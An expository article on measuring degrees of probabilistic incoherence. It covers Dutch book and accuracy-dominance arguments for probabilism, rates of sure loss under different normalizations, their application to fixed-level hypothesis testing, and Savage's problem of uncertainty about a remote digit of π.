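# Degrees of probabilistic incoherence and the accuracy case for approximate coherence

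## Coherent credences and why real reasoners lack them

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Many philosophers and statisticians hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability, a view called probabilism. Credences are coherent if they obey these rules and incoherent otherwise. Human beings have incoherent credences, because nobody can make a large body of opinions obey the rules perfectly. Since the 1990s, a small number of researchers have tried to measure how badly a given set of credences breaks the rules, and have asked whether a person who cannot stop breaking them gains anything by breaking them less.

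A credence function assigns a credence to every statement in some set. A possible world here is a consistent assignment of true or false to each of those statements. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) states the axioms of probability as three laws for credences: a logical truth gets credence 1, no credence is negative, and when a statement divides into mutually incompatible alternatives, its credence equals the sum of theirs.

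A credence function on a set of statements is coherent if it can be extended to a function that obeys these laws on every statement built from the set with "and", "or" and "not". The extension is needed because credences can be incoherent even when additivity doesn't apply to them directly. Suppose a reasoner has only two credences, 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will rain and blow a gale. These are incoherent because any additive extension would have to give "rain without a gale" a credence of −0.2.

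Coherence also has a geometric description, due to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti. If we write 1 for truth and 0 for falsehood, each world becomes a list of ones and zeros, and the coherent credence functions are exactly the weighted averages of those lists.

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a statement A and credence 0.6 in its negation. The two possible worlds are (1, 0), where A is true, and (0, 1), where A is false. Their weighted averages form the line segment between them, on which the two coordinates add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the segment because its coordinates add up to 1.2.

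### A sure loss

De Finetti connected credences to action by treating them as prices. If a ticket pays $1 when A is true and nothing otherwise, a reasoner with credence 0.6 in A regards 60 cents as its fair price and will buy or sell it for that amount. A bettor then chooses which tickets to buy from her and which to sell to her. If she has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, the bettor sells her a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. A set of bets like this, each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together certain to lose her money, is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents.

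If a reasoner's credences are coherent, no package of bets at prices set by those credences can lose money in every world. Her credences are probabilities, so each bet, and any package of them, has an expected payoff of zero by her own credences. A package that lost money in every world would have a negative expected payoff.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane state the general condition in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. For each statement the bettor picks a number, positive to make the reasoner buy that many tickets and negative to make her sell them. Her credences are incoherent if some choice of numbers for finitely many statements makes her lose at least a fixed positive amount in every world. Doubling all the numbers doubles the loss, so the 20 cents alone does not measure how incoherent she is. The same three statisticians developed rates of sure loss, which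 divide the loss by the size of the bets.

Schervish and colleagues report de Finetti's worry that a person who must post prices for an opponent may adjust them according to what she thinks the opponent believes. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara raised a different objection in 1979, that a guaranteed loss of money has no bearing on whether the beliefs behind it are true. Brian Skyrms read the Dutch book as a way of dramatizing a fault the reasoner has before anyone bets against her. In the example, she values a pair of tickets at $1.20 although the pair is a guaranteed dollar under another description. Joyce agrees with this reading of the argument but still finds it inadequate, because it shows an inconsistency in what the reasoner would pay for things without explaining what is wrong with her beliefs as beliefs about the world.

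### A sure loss of accuracy

De Finetti had a second test of coherence, and it avoids both the opponent and, with some reinterpretation, the money. It scores credences by how far they are from the truth. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, after the meteorologist George Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each statement, take the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 or 0), square it, and add up the results:

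$$\text{Brier}(c, w) = \sum_{X} \big(w(X) - c(X)\big)^2$$

Here $c$ is the credence function, $w$ the world and $X$ runs over the statements. Lower is better. (Some writers, Joyce among them, average instead of adding, which changes no comparison between credence functions on the same statements.)

If A is true, the credences (0.6, 0.6) score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, they score 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The coherent credences (0.5, 0.5) score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both worlds. The reasoner could therefore have been more accurate by 0.02 without knowing anything about A. Her credences are accuracy-dominated, meaning that a single alternative is less inaccurate in every possible world.

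Only coherent credences with a value for A between about 0.49 and 0.51 are more accurate than (0.6, 0.6) whether A is true or false. Suppose she instead keeps 0.6 for A and cuts her credence in not-A to 0.4. She is now coherent, and she scores 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if it is false, but the second score is worse than the one her original credences would have received.

The result holds for squared error and for a large family of other scores, all of which are strictly proper, meaning that a reasoner with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score better than any others. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a forecaster whose credence in an event is 0.6. Under squared error she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Under absolute error, where the penalty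 is the distance from the truth, the corresponding figures are 0.48 and 0.47, so she expects to do better by exaggerating, which means absolute error is not strictly proper.

Joyce returned to the subject in 2009 with *Accuracy and Coherence*, adapting an argument of Allan Gibbard's to defend this property even when the aim is to judge beliefs and nobody is paying forecasters. Someone whose credences imply that other credences would be more accurate has reason, by her own standards, not to rely on the ones she has. If a score puts plainly reasonable credences in that position, the score is at fault. Joyce's test case is a fair die. A sensible person has credence 5/6 that it will not land on 1, the same for 2, and so on through the six faces. Her absolute errors add up to 5/3 however the die lands. A person who is certain of all six statements, which together are contradictory, has a total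 absolute error of exactly 1. A measure of accuracy that ranks the second person above the first is hard to take seriously. Joyce concedes that the argument has force only so far as people agree beforehand that some such credences are rational, though they seem likely to agree about fair dice.

The theorem applies to any inaccuracy measure that is additive (the total is the sum of the scores for the separate statements), continuous (small changes in credence make small changes in score) and strictly proper. Under such a measure, every incoherent credence function is accuracy-dominated by some coherent one, and no coherent credence function is dominated. The second result is essential, because if coherent credences were dominated too, being dominated would not count against incoherent ones.

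De Finetti proved this for squared error. In 1998, Joyce extended the first half to every measure satisfying a list of constraints. In 2009, he admitted that some of the constraints lacked a good justification and were much stronger than necessary, and that he had not adequately defended the second half in the original paper.

Predd and colleagues proved both halves for the additive, continuous and strictly proper measures. The argument is short once one has the notion of a divergence, a measure of how far one credence function is from another that need not be symmetric, as ordinary distance is. Each of these scores yields a divergence such that the penalty at a world equals the divergence between that world and the credences, plus a constant that depends on the world alone. Take incoherent credences $f$, and let $g$ be the nearest coherent credences. Then for every world $w$

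$$d(w, g) \le d(w, f) - d(g, f)$$

and since $d(g, f)$ is greater than zero, $g$ is closer than $f$ to every world. For the Brier score the divergence is squared distance, the nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the inequality reads 0.50 ≤ 0.52 − 0.02. For the other half, suppose $g$ is at least as close as $f$ to every world. It follows that $g$ is at least as close as $f$ to every weighted average of worlds. If $f$ is coherent, $f$ is itself such an average, and nothing other than $f$ is as close to $f$ as $f$ is.

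The logarithmic score gives the same result for the example. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence given to whichever answer is true. In both worlds, the total penalty is about 1.43 for (0.6, 0.6) and 1.39 for (0.5, 0.5).

Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions. Richard Pettigrew announced a proof without additivity, but it had flaws, and Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss then supplied correct proofs, as Pruss (2021) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*. Pruss also replaces continuity with a weaker condition and shows that no weaker one will do. Some such condition is necessary because Schervish and colleagues construct strictly proper but discontinuous scores under which no coherent credences dominate certain incoherent ones. Nobody has much reason to measure accuracy with such scores, and the theorem is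 about as secure as results in this area get. Its philosophical use depends on further premises, chiefly that accuracy is what matters in a credence and that a rational person does not hold dominated credences.

### The remote digit of π

A person who notices that she has credence 0.6 in both a statement and its negation can easily correct the mistake. But the axioms cover every statement in the set at once. Fifty statements can have up to 2^50 combinations of truth values, more than a quadrillion, and the logical relations among the statements determine which combinations are possible worlds. The fifty credences are coherent if and only if they are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. Someone with ordinary opinions about an election, and about what inflation and the oil price will do before it, has at least fifty credences, and fixing one inconsistency will often produce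 another.

The axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, however long its proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking answered that the problem is "entirely general" and arises for logical consequence as well. If one statement follows from another, a coherent reasoner has at least as much credence in the conclusion as in the premise, so she must in effect notice every entailment among the things she has opinions about.

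The case also shows how little the accuracy theorem helps a limited reasoner. Someone who has not computed the digit will sensibly have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities, and these credences add up to 1. Yet if the digit is 7, it is 7 in every mathematically possible world, and in all of them her credences score 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 while certainty in 7 scores 0. Her credences are therefore dominated, and she can find out what dominates them only by doing the computation she had good reason to skip. A theorist could make her credences coherent by admitting worlds in which π has other digits, but coherence would then have nothing to do with getting the mathematics right.

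### An ideal nobody reaches

One conclusion critics have drawn is that coherence cannot be a requirement on human beings, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Probabilists can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing judging a set of credences from telling a reasoner what to do, since the word "irrational" is used for both. Joyce explicitly treats inaccuracy scores as tools with which a third party judges the quality of opinions. On his view, believing is not an action, and a bad score does not imply that the reasoner should have done something differently or should do something now. The person who left the digit of π uncomputed spent her time well, even though her credences fall short of the ideal.

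Using coherence only to judge reasoners does not answer the other objection. If the only possible verdict is "incoherent", everyone gets it. The reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A gets the same verdict as one with credence 0.99 in both, though the second is plainly in a worse position. The accuracy theorem does not separate them either, since both are dominated. People can't learn how well they are doing from such a standard, and the epistemologists Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga argued that appeals to ideal rationality leave probabilism either implausible or irrelevant.

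Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal can still be relevant to people who fall short of it, provided there is a sense in which some of them come closer to it than others. He compares them to a machinist who is given a specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but the specification still allows the customer to rank the parts by how close they come. It also obliges the machinist to make rounder parts if the equipment improves, and gives the trade a reason to improve the equipment. Zynda argues that coherence plays the same role for people with limited powers of reasoning.

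The reply works for the machinist because a gauge can measure how far a part deviates from a cylinder, and because a rounder part fits its neighbours better and wears more slowly. A defender of coherence likewise needs a way to measure how far credences are from being coherent, and a reason to think that less incoherent credences are better.

Degrees of incoherence are hard to measure because different measures can disagree. Suppose one reasoner has credence 0.6 in both a statement and its negation, and another has credence 0.4 in each of three statements, exactly one of which is true. Both sets of credences add up to 1.2, so a bettor who sells either reasoner a $1 ticket on each statement, at prices matching the credences, gains 20 cents. But the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences is 0.02 for the pair and about 0.013 for the trio. Whether the two reasoners are equally incoherent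 therefore depends on the measure, and Zynda's ordering of incoherent belief functions is one proposal among several.

Even with a measure of incoherence, we still need an argument that less incoherence is better. Changing one's credences in A and not-A from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) removes all the incoherence, but if A is false, it leaves the reasoner further from the truth.

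## Incoherence measured by the rate of sure loss

Rounding can make a coherent reasoner incoherent. If she rounds her credences to ten decimal places, they may no longer add up as they should, and the same can happen if she rounds them to two. By de Finetti's test both sets are simply incoherent, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask whether they are equally defective. (IP stands for imprecise probabilities.)

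Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treated each bet as an investment by both sides and measured incoherence by the rate at which the reasoner is sure to lose. Their 2002 paper, *Measures of incoherence*, sets out a more general method. They call the reasoner the bookie and the bettor the gambler. Robert Nau's flexible 1989 framework includes one of their rates as a special case, but later work on degrees of incoherence builds on their version.

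### Dividing the loss by the size of the bets

Since the bettor can double the sure loss by doubling the bets, we have to divide the loss by a measure of the size of the bets, which Schervish and colleagues call a normalization.

They also allow the reasoner to post two prices for a ticket: a lower price, which is the most she will pay for it, and an upper price, which is the least she will sell it for. Someone who doesn't want to buy or sell a ticket on rain at 60 cents can post prices of 50 and 70 cents. A credence is the special case in which the two prices are equal, so she will both buy and sell at that price. If her lower price is above her upper price, the bettor can sell her a ticket at her lower price, buy it back at her upper price and keep the difference.

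There are three natural ways to size a single bet. Suppose the reasoner buys a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents.

- Her own possible loss is 60 cents.
- The bettor's possible loss is 40 cents, since the bettor has 60 cents in hand and may have to pay out a dollar.
- The stake is the full dollar.

If she sells the ticket, the first two figures swap and the stake remains a dollar. Schervish and colleagues call the possible losses escrows, because each is the deposit a player would have to make to guarantee payment. They call the stake the neutral normalization. For a ticket priced between 0 and $1, the stake is the sum of the two possible losses, so dividing by it gives a lower rate than dividing by either loss alone.

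A Dutch book usually takes several bets, so we also need a size for the whole package. Schervish and colleagues require this size to depend only on the sizes of the separate bets, because otherwise the normalization would already measure part of the incoherence. For example, if the reasoner buys a ticket on A at price $p$ and one on not-A at price $q$, her net gain is $1 - p - q$ in every world, and that number is enough to determine whether $p$ and $q$ are coherent.

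The other conditions are easy to accept. Doubling every bet doubles the size of the package, so the rate does not depend on the scale of the betting. The order of the bets makes no difference. Increasing a bet never makes the package smaller, a small change in a bet changes the package's size only slightly, and a bet of size zero adds nothing. A package of one bet has the size of that bet, and no package is larger than the sum of its bets' sizes.

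These conditions allow many ways of combining sizes, but the result always lies between the maximum, meaning the size of the largest single bet, and the sum. The last condition rules out anything above the sum. The result cannot be below the maximum, because shrinking every other bet to zero never increases the size of the package, and the package then has the size of the one bet that remains.

Suppose we measure the size of each bet by its stake. Dividing the sure loss by the sum of the stakes is then equivalent to letting the bettor spread $1 of stakes in any way over bets at the reasoner's prices. Dividing by the largest stake instead lets the bettor stake up to $1 on every statement.

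### The rate in the running example

Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ be bets that the reasoner accepts, $e(Y_i)$ the size of each, and $f$ the rule for combining sizes. Let $G$ be her sure loss, the amount she loses in the world where she does best (zero if she breaks even or gains in some world). The rate of loss for this package is

$$H = \frac{G(Y_1, \dots, Y_n)}{f\big(e(Y_1), \dots, e(Y_n)\big)}$$

The rate of incoherence is the largest value of $H$ that the bettor can reach by choosing the stakes.

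Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, and the bettor sells her $a$ tickets on A and $b$ tickets on not-A, with $a$ at least as large as $b$. She does best if A is true, in which case she gains $0.4a$ on the first bet and loses $0.6b$ on the second. Her sure loss is therefore $0.6b - 0.4a$, so the bettor can make a Dutch book with unequal stakes as long as $a$ is less than $1.5b$.

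Dividing by the sum of the stakes, $a + b$, gives $b/(a+b) - 0.4$. This is largest when the stakes are equal, which makes the rate 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Dividing by the larger stake gives $0.6\,b/a - 0.4$, which is also largest at equal stakes, where it is 0.2.

The same calculation works for the other normalizations. It also works for the reasoner with credence 0.4 in each of three statements, exactly one of which is true, who is also sure to lose 20 cents on $1 tickets.

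| Size of one bet | Sizes combined by | 0.6 in each of two | 0.4 in each of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner's possible loss | sum | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Reasoner's possible loss | maximum | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Bettor's possible loss | sum | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Bettor's possible loss | maximum | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Stake | sum | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Stake | maximum | 0.200 | 0.200 |

On two of the six measures, the reasoners are equally incoherent. The first is more incoherent on three, and the second on one. The ranking can reverse because the reasoner and the bettor risk different amounts. The second reasoner risks at most 40 cents on a ticket, against 60 cents for the first, so the same 20-cent loss is a larger share of the most she risks on any ticket. But the bettor has to risk 60 cents on each of three tickets to take 20 cents from the second reasoner, and only 40 cents on each of two to take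 it from the first.

Schervish and colleagues do not choose one of the six. They use several normalizations to find a plausible range for the degree of incoherence, and the table shows how wide the range can be even for two or three credences. (The two stake-based rates are also distances to the nearest coherent credences, in two different senses of distance.)

### Several alternatives

The statisticians have general formulas for a partition, a set of statements exactly one of which must be true. Suppose the reasoner's credences in the $n$ statements of a partition add up to $q$, which is less than 1. For each statement, the bettor buys a ticket from her that pays $1 if the statement is true, at a price equal to her credence in it. She receives $q$ dollars in total, pays out $1 on the true statement, and loses $1 - q$ dollars.

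To find the rates under the sum, we only need to add up the sizes of the tickets. Her own possible losses add up to $n - q$, the bettor's to $q$, and the stakes to $n$. The rates are therefore

$$\frac{1-q}{n-q}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{q}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{n}$$

for the reasoner's possible loss, the bettor's possible loss and the stake, in that order.

When the lower prices add up to $p > 1$, the bettor sells her the tickets instead, so she pays $p$ and gets $1 back. If we measure the size of the bets by her own possible loss, the rate is $(p-1)/p$, regardless of how many alternatives there are or how the total is divided among them. The two reasoners in the table therefore have the same rate in the first row, since both sets of credences add up to 1.2.

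The other two sizes are more complicated, because the bettor can sometimes get a higher rate by leaving a ticket out. Schervish and colleagues describe a reasoner who posts lower prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for three alternatives. If the bettor sells her all three tickets, she pays $1.60, gets $1 back, and loses 60 cents on $3 of stakes, a rate of 0.2. If the bettor sells her only the second and third, she pays $1.50, gets back at most $1, and loses at least 50 cents on $2 of stakes, a rate of 0.25. Including the 10-cent ticket lowers the rate because it adds only 10 cents to her sure loss but $1 to the stakes.

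If we instead measure the size of the bets by her possible loss, the cheap ticket adds 10 cents to both her sure loss and the size of the package. The bettor then gains by including it, because the rate rises from 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.333 with two tickets to 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 with all three.

Measuring the gain against the bettor's possible loss can also make it worth leaving a ticket out. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares two sets of lower prices that both add up to 1.5. At prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the bettor has to sell all three tickets and risks $1.50 to gain 50 cents, a rate of 1/3. At 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, selling all three also gives a rate of 1/3, but selling only the first two risks 70 cents to gain 30, a rate of 3/7.

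The bettor does best by selling the tickets in order from most to least expensive, the same number of each, and stopping when the next one is too cheap to raise the rate. If the reasoner has paid $S$ in total for the first $k$ tickets, another at price $r$ raises the rate only if $(k-1)r > S - 1$. In the example, the first two tickets cost $1.30 in total, so the third would raise the rate only if it cost more than 30 cents.

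As a result, some of a reasoner's credences can have no effect on her rate. With 0.6 and 0.7 for the first two alternatives, she could post any lower price up to 0.3 for the third and the rate would stay at 3/7. The rate measures the most profitable set of bets against her, so she can correct a price that plays no part in those bets without lowering her rate.

### Paying too much for a certainty

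A good measure of incoherence should change only slightly when a price changes slightly. Dividing the sure loss by the largest possible loss does not meet this condition for quantities whose value is already fixed. Suppose a voucher is worth 50 cents in every possible world, and a reasoner will pay 51 cents for it. She is sure to lose 1 cent, which is also the most she can lose, so her rate is 1. If she will pay 90 cents, her sure loss and her largest possible loss are both 40 cents, so her rate is still 1. At exactly 50 cents, the rate drops to 0.

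If we measure a bet's size by the bettor's possible loss, the result is even odder. A bettor who sells the voucher for more than it is worth cannot lose, so we divide the sure loss by zero and get an infinite rate. If we use the stake instead, the rate is 0.01 at 51 cents and 0.40 at 90 cents, and it shrinks to zero as the price approaches 50 cents.

Schervish and colleagues report general theorems behind this example. Dividing by the sum of the stakes gives a rate that varies continuously with the prices and the quantities. Dividing by the largest stake gives a continuous rate when the bettor has finitely many bets to choose from. Measuring bet size by either side's possible loss gives a continuous rate only if each price is coherent on its own by some margin.

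A ticket on a logical truth pays $1 in every world. A reasoner with credence 0.99 in that truth will sell the ticket for 99 cents and is sure to lose one cent, which is also the most she can lose. Dividing her sure loss by her greatest possible loss gives a rate of incoherence of 1, the same as for someone with credence 0.01 in the same truth. If we divide by the $1 stake instead, her rate is 0.01 and the other person's is 0.99.

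Measuring the rate of loss relative to the stake has another advantage. If one reasoner loses more than another on the same Dutch book, we would expect her rate of loss on that book to be higher. This is always true if we use the stake, but if we use the possible losses we need to add a condition that excludes bets on which one side cannot lose.

The stake also has weaknesses. Suppose the reasoner prices one quantity at $p$ and another, which always pays twice as much, at $2p$. Half as many tickets on the second quantity produce the same payoffs, but the bettor's stake, which counts tickets, is halved, so the rate goes up. This problem does not arise when all tickets pay $1. The three statisticians do not find it troubling, because an incoherent reasoner need not price the second quantity at $2p$. They also admitted in 2002 that they had not found a practical interpretation of the stake comparable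 to the deposit that covers a possible loss. They thought that the stake might have better mathematical properties on balance, but they went on working with all three sizes.

### Testing every hypothesis at the 0.05 level

The 1998 paper suggested two areas of application, arbitrage in financial markets and the methods of classical statistics. The example that the three statisticians worked out most fully is the scientific convention of testing hypotheses at a fixed level. A test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one, and its level is the probability of the first error. Many scientists fix the level at 0.05 however much data they have, and accept whatever probability of the second error results. Bayesians have long known that this practice conflicts with maximizing expected utility. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish,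 Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) used their measure to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

Classical statisticians do not bet on hypotheses, so their preferences between tests have to serve as bets. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 under the null hypothesis and mean 1 under the alternative. Its standard deviation shrinks with more data, so averaging four observations cuts it in half.

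With a standard deviation of 1, the best test at level 0.05 misses a true alternative with probability 0.740, and the best test at level 0.10 misses it with probability 0.611. A statistician who follows the convention prefers the first test. On Schervish and colleagues' reading, she therefore considers favourable a gamble that pays her the difference between the two tests' error probabilities. She gains 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 if the null hypothesis is true and loses about 0.13 if the alternative is true. This is the same as buying 0.18 of a ticket on the null hypothesis at a price of 0.7217 per ticket.

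When the standard deviation is 2, she prefers the 0.05 test to the best test at level 0.01, so by the same reasoning she will sell tickets on the null hypothesis at 0.6975. Since she also buys them at 0.7217, she loses 0.0242 on each ticket she buys and sells, whichever hypothesis is true. The most she could lose is 0.7217 on the purchase and 0.3025 on the sale. Dividing the sure loss by the sum of these amounts gives a rate of about 0.024.

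The bettor can do better by choosing other tests to trade. A Bayesian who wanted to minimize expected errors would use the 0.05 test with a standard deviation of 1 if her prior credence in the null hypothesis were 0.7586. With a standard deviation of 2, she would use it if that credence were 0.6676. If we write $p_0$ for the higher credence and $p_1$ for the lower, the largest rate from two such trades is

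$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 + p_0 - p_1} = \frac{0.091}{1.091} \approx 0.083$$

In effect, the statistician's prior credence in the null hypothesis depends on how precise her data will be. On the same measure, the reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A has a rate of 0.167, so in this example the convention is about half as incoherent as that reasoner.

In *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Malinsky doubts that such results give scientists a reason to change their methods. The loss is certain only if the bettor takes the two trades in particular amounts, which in the example with a rate of 0.024 are about 5.6 units of one and 7.6 of the other. Malinsky argues that these multipliers correspond to nothing in a laboratory. A scientist gains nothing by repeating a test on the same data, and it is unclear what performing it 5.6 times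 would mean. If we read the multipliers as probabilities of carrying out one test or the other, the argument depends on a disputed principle about how to treat randomly chosen experiments. He adds that the three statisticians aimed to measure incoherence and never claimed that scientists had to change their methods.

Malinsky thinks the work of Seidenfeld and colleagues supports a different criticism of fixed-level testing that does not involve gambling. They illustrate it with an example that goes back to David Cox in 1958. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the standard deviation will be 1.333 or 0.333. A scientist who always tests at 0.05 misses a true alternative with probability 0.814 in the first case and 0.088 in the second, an average of 0.451. If she tests at 0.07 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, her average level is still 0.05, but her average probability of missing a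 true alternative falls to 0.449. The second policy is better by the standards of classical statistics, if she cares about averages over experiments she might have performed.

Malinsky has a good objection to using the Dutch book to convert non-Bayesians, but it does not affect the figure of 0.083, which measures how far the convention is from the behaviour of any single Bayesian.

The other classical methods that Schervish and colleagues examine get very different results. One is the minimax estimator of a proportion, which minimizes the worst-case expected error. Using it with samples of both one and four observations has a rate of at least 0.0011 by the sum of the stakes, although they had not solved the general problem of finding the largest rate. Another is the usual two-sided test of whether a mean is exactly zero, against the alternative that it is anything else. Here no package of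 trades between tests produces a sure loss, even if the level changes arbitrarily with the precision of the data. When the true mean is far enough from zero, every such test detects it almost certainly, so the trades are worth almost nothing there and cannot cost the statistician a fixed amount everywhere. (A separate argument covers the case in which the mean has known limits.)

### Pricing from an incoherent position

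A reasoner who knows she is incoherent still has to set prices for new bets. Schervish and colleagues ask which prices would not increase her rate of sure loss.

Suppose her credences in three alternatives are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and she has to price a contract that pays nothing if the first is true, $50 if the second is and $100 if the third is. If she multiplies each payoff by her credence and adds up the results, she gets $35. The statisticians call this sum a pseudo-expectation and write it as $\mu$. It is not an ordinary expected value, because her credences add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

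Let $q$ be the total of her credences, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ the smallest and largest payoffs of the contract. If $q$ is less than 1 and we divide by the sum of the bettor's possible losses, a price $p_X$ leaves the rate unchanged exactly when

$$\mu + (1-q)\,x_{\min} \;\le\; p_X \;\le\; \mu + (1-q)\,x_{\max}$$

She can choose any price from $35 to $55 for this contract by dividing the missing 0.2 among the three outcomes. Putting all of it on the outcome that pays nothing gives $35, and putting all of it on the outcome that pays $100 gives $55. Her rate stays at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in either case.

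The range is narrower if we size the bets by the reasoner's own possible loss. The lower limit comes from splitting the missing probability equally among all outcomes except the best, and the upper limit from splitting it equally among all except the worst. In the example, the range is $40 to $50. If her credences add up to more than 1, she has to subtract the excess instead. The limits are then $\mu - (q-1)x_{\max}$ and $\mu - (q-1)x_{\min}$, except that the price must also stay between the smallest and largest payoffs. If her credences add up to exactly 1, the only safe price is the ordinary expected value.

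The first of these ranges also has a coherent interpretation, which gave the 1999 paper its title. Scaled up to add up to 1, the three credences become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Giving this distribution a weight of 0.8 and any other distribution a weight of 0.2 produces a mixture, and statisticians call the set of all such mixtures an ε-contamination model, with ε here equal to 0.2. Across this set, the contract's expected value ranges from $35 to $55. An incoherent reasoner whose credences add up to less than 1 can therefore price the contract like a coherent person who has not settled on one distribution.

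Bayes' rule passes the same test. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the third alternative is true, pays nothing if the first is true, and is refunded if the second is true. A coherent reasoner prices this ticket at her conditional credence in the third alternative given that the second is false, which is $p_3/(p_1 + p_3)$. An incoherent reasoner can use the same formula, which in the example gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

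To check that this price is safe, treat the ticket as a contract that pays its own price $p_X$ when the second alternative is true. The condition then becomes

$$p_2\,p_X + p_3 \;\le\; p_X \;\le\; p_2\,p_X + p_3 + (1-q)$$

With $p_X = p_3/(p_1+p_3)$, the difference between $p_X$ and $p_2 p_X + p_3$ is $(1-q)p_X$. Since $p_X$ is between 0 and 1, the difference lies between 0 and $1-q$, and the condition holds whatever the three credences are. Seidenfeld and colleagues sum up the result as "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule". The same algebra works for the ranges that use the reasoner's own possible loss, including the one for credences that sum to more than 1.

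The result shows that setting the price by Bayes' rule does not make the bettor more exploitable, but other prices can be just as safe. In the example, any price for the called-off ticket between about 0.29 and 0.57 is equally safe when sure loss is measured relative to the bettor's possible loss. A safe price also does not reduce the incoherence she already has. The result concerns a price that she posts now for a conditional bet, and Seidenfeld and colleagues warn against confusing such prices with a rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. A single update by Bayes' rule can leave an incoherent reasoner with a higher rate of sure loss than before.

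### Uncertainty about mathematics

In 2019 the three statisticians applied this to Savage's problem of the remote digit of π, using the sixth decimal digit, which is 2. Any expected value other than 2 exposes the reasoner to a sure loss, even if she has never seen more than the first five digits.

Some existing proposals avoid the problem by weakening the logic, so that the model no longer requires the reasoner to recognize every consequence of her beliefs. Daniel Garber and Haim Gaifman developed versions of this idea, and Hacking's proposal let the reasoner determine which possibilities to consider. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a real person's gaps in reasoning need not match any of the weaker logics, and that none of the proposals includes an account of how such a person should make decisions. They also ask what would remain of the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences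 if reasoners could choose their own possibilities.

The other approach uses I. J. Good's idea of an assistant (a "stooge") who sees all the data and passes on only a part. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, the assistant picks points at random in a circle and tells the statistician only whether each one landed in a certain region. The region is an inscribed square, which covers $2/\pi$ of the circle's area, but the assistant doesn't tell her this. The statistician can then be uncertain about the region's share of the area without being incoherent, because as far as she knows it could be any number from 0 to 1.

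In their illustration, she starts with a uniform distribution over the possible shares. After $10^{16}$ points, of which a fraction of 0.63661977236 land in the region, her credence that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is above 0.999. The assistant, who knows that the share is $2/\pi$, can tell her that she should be at least that confident that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2. But the method requires a substitute quantity that hides exactly the mathematics she has overlooked, and Seidenfeld and colleagues see no general way to find one.

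Their own proposal does not use the assistant. They concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, measure the incoherence by the rate of sure loss, and let the reasoner learn from computations by Bayes' rule. She knows that the square's share is $2/\pi$ and that $2/\pi$ is a constant, but she still spreads her credence over its possible values and updates on the random points as if it were an ordinary unknown. They use the stake-based rate because the rate based on possible losses breaks down for constants. For a single constant quantity with true value $c$ and price $p$, the stake-based rate is $|c - p|$.

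In support they state a convergence result, with several assumptions:

- The unknown quantity has finitely many numerical components.
- The reasoner's initial credences may be incoherent, but they give some weight to every possible value.
- Her credences about the data, given each value of the unknown, are coherent, and they differ from one value to another.
- The observations are independent and follow the same distribution once the value of the unknown is fixed.

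If she then updates by Bayes' rule, with probability 1 her credences concentrate on the true value and her stake-based rate of incoherence converges to zero. Seidenfeld and colleagues presented this corollary on conference slides without a proof. It is plausible because it resembles well-known theorems showing that coherent Bayesians' credences concentrate on the truth under similar conditions, but it is less certain than a published theorem.

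Even if the result is correct, it helps a limited reasoner less than it seems to. It describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, and does not show how incoherent she will be after the amount of computation she can do. The third assumption also requires her to know exactly how the answer to the mathematical question affects the probability of each observation. This is easy when she is sampling points from a circle, but much harder when she is judging whether a conjecture is true from a few failed attempts to prove it.

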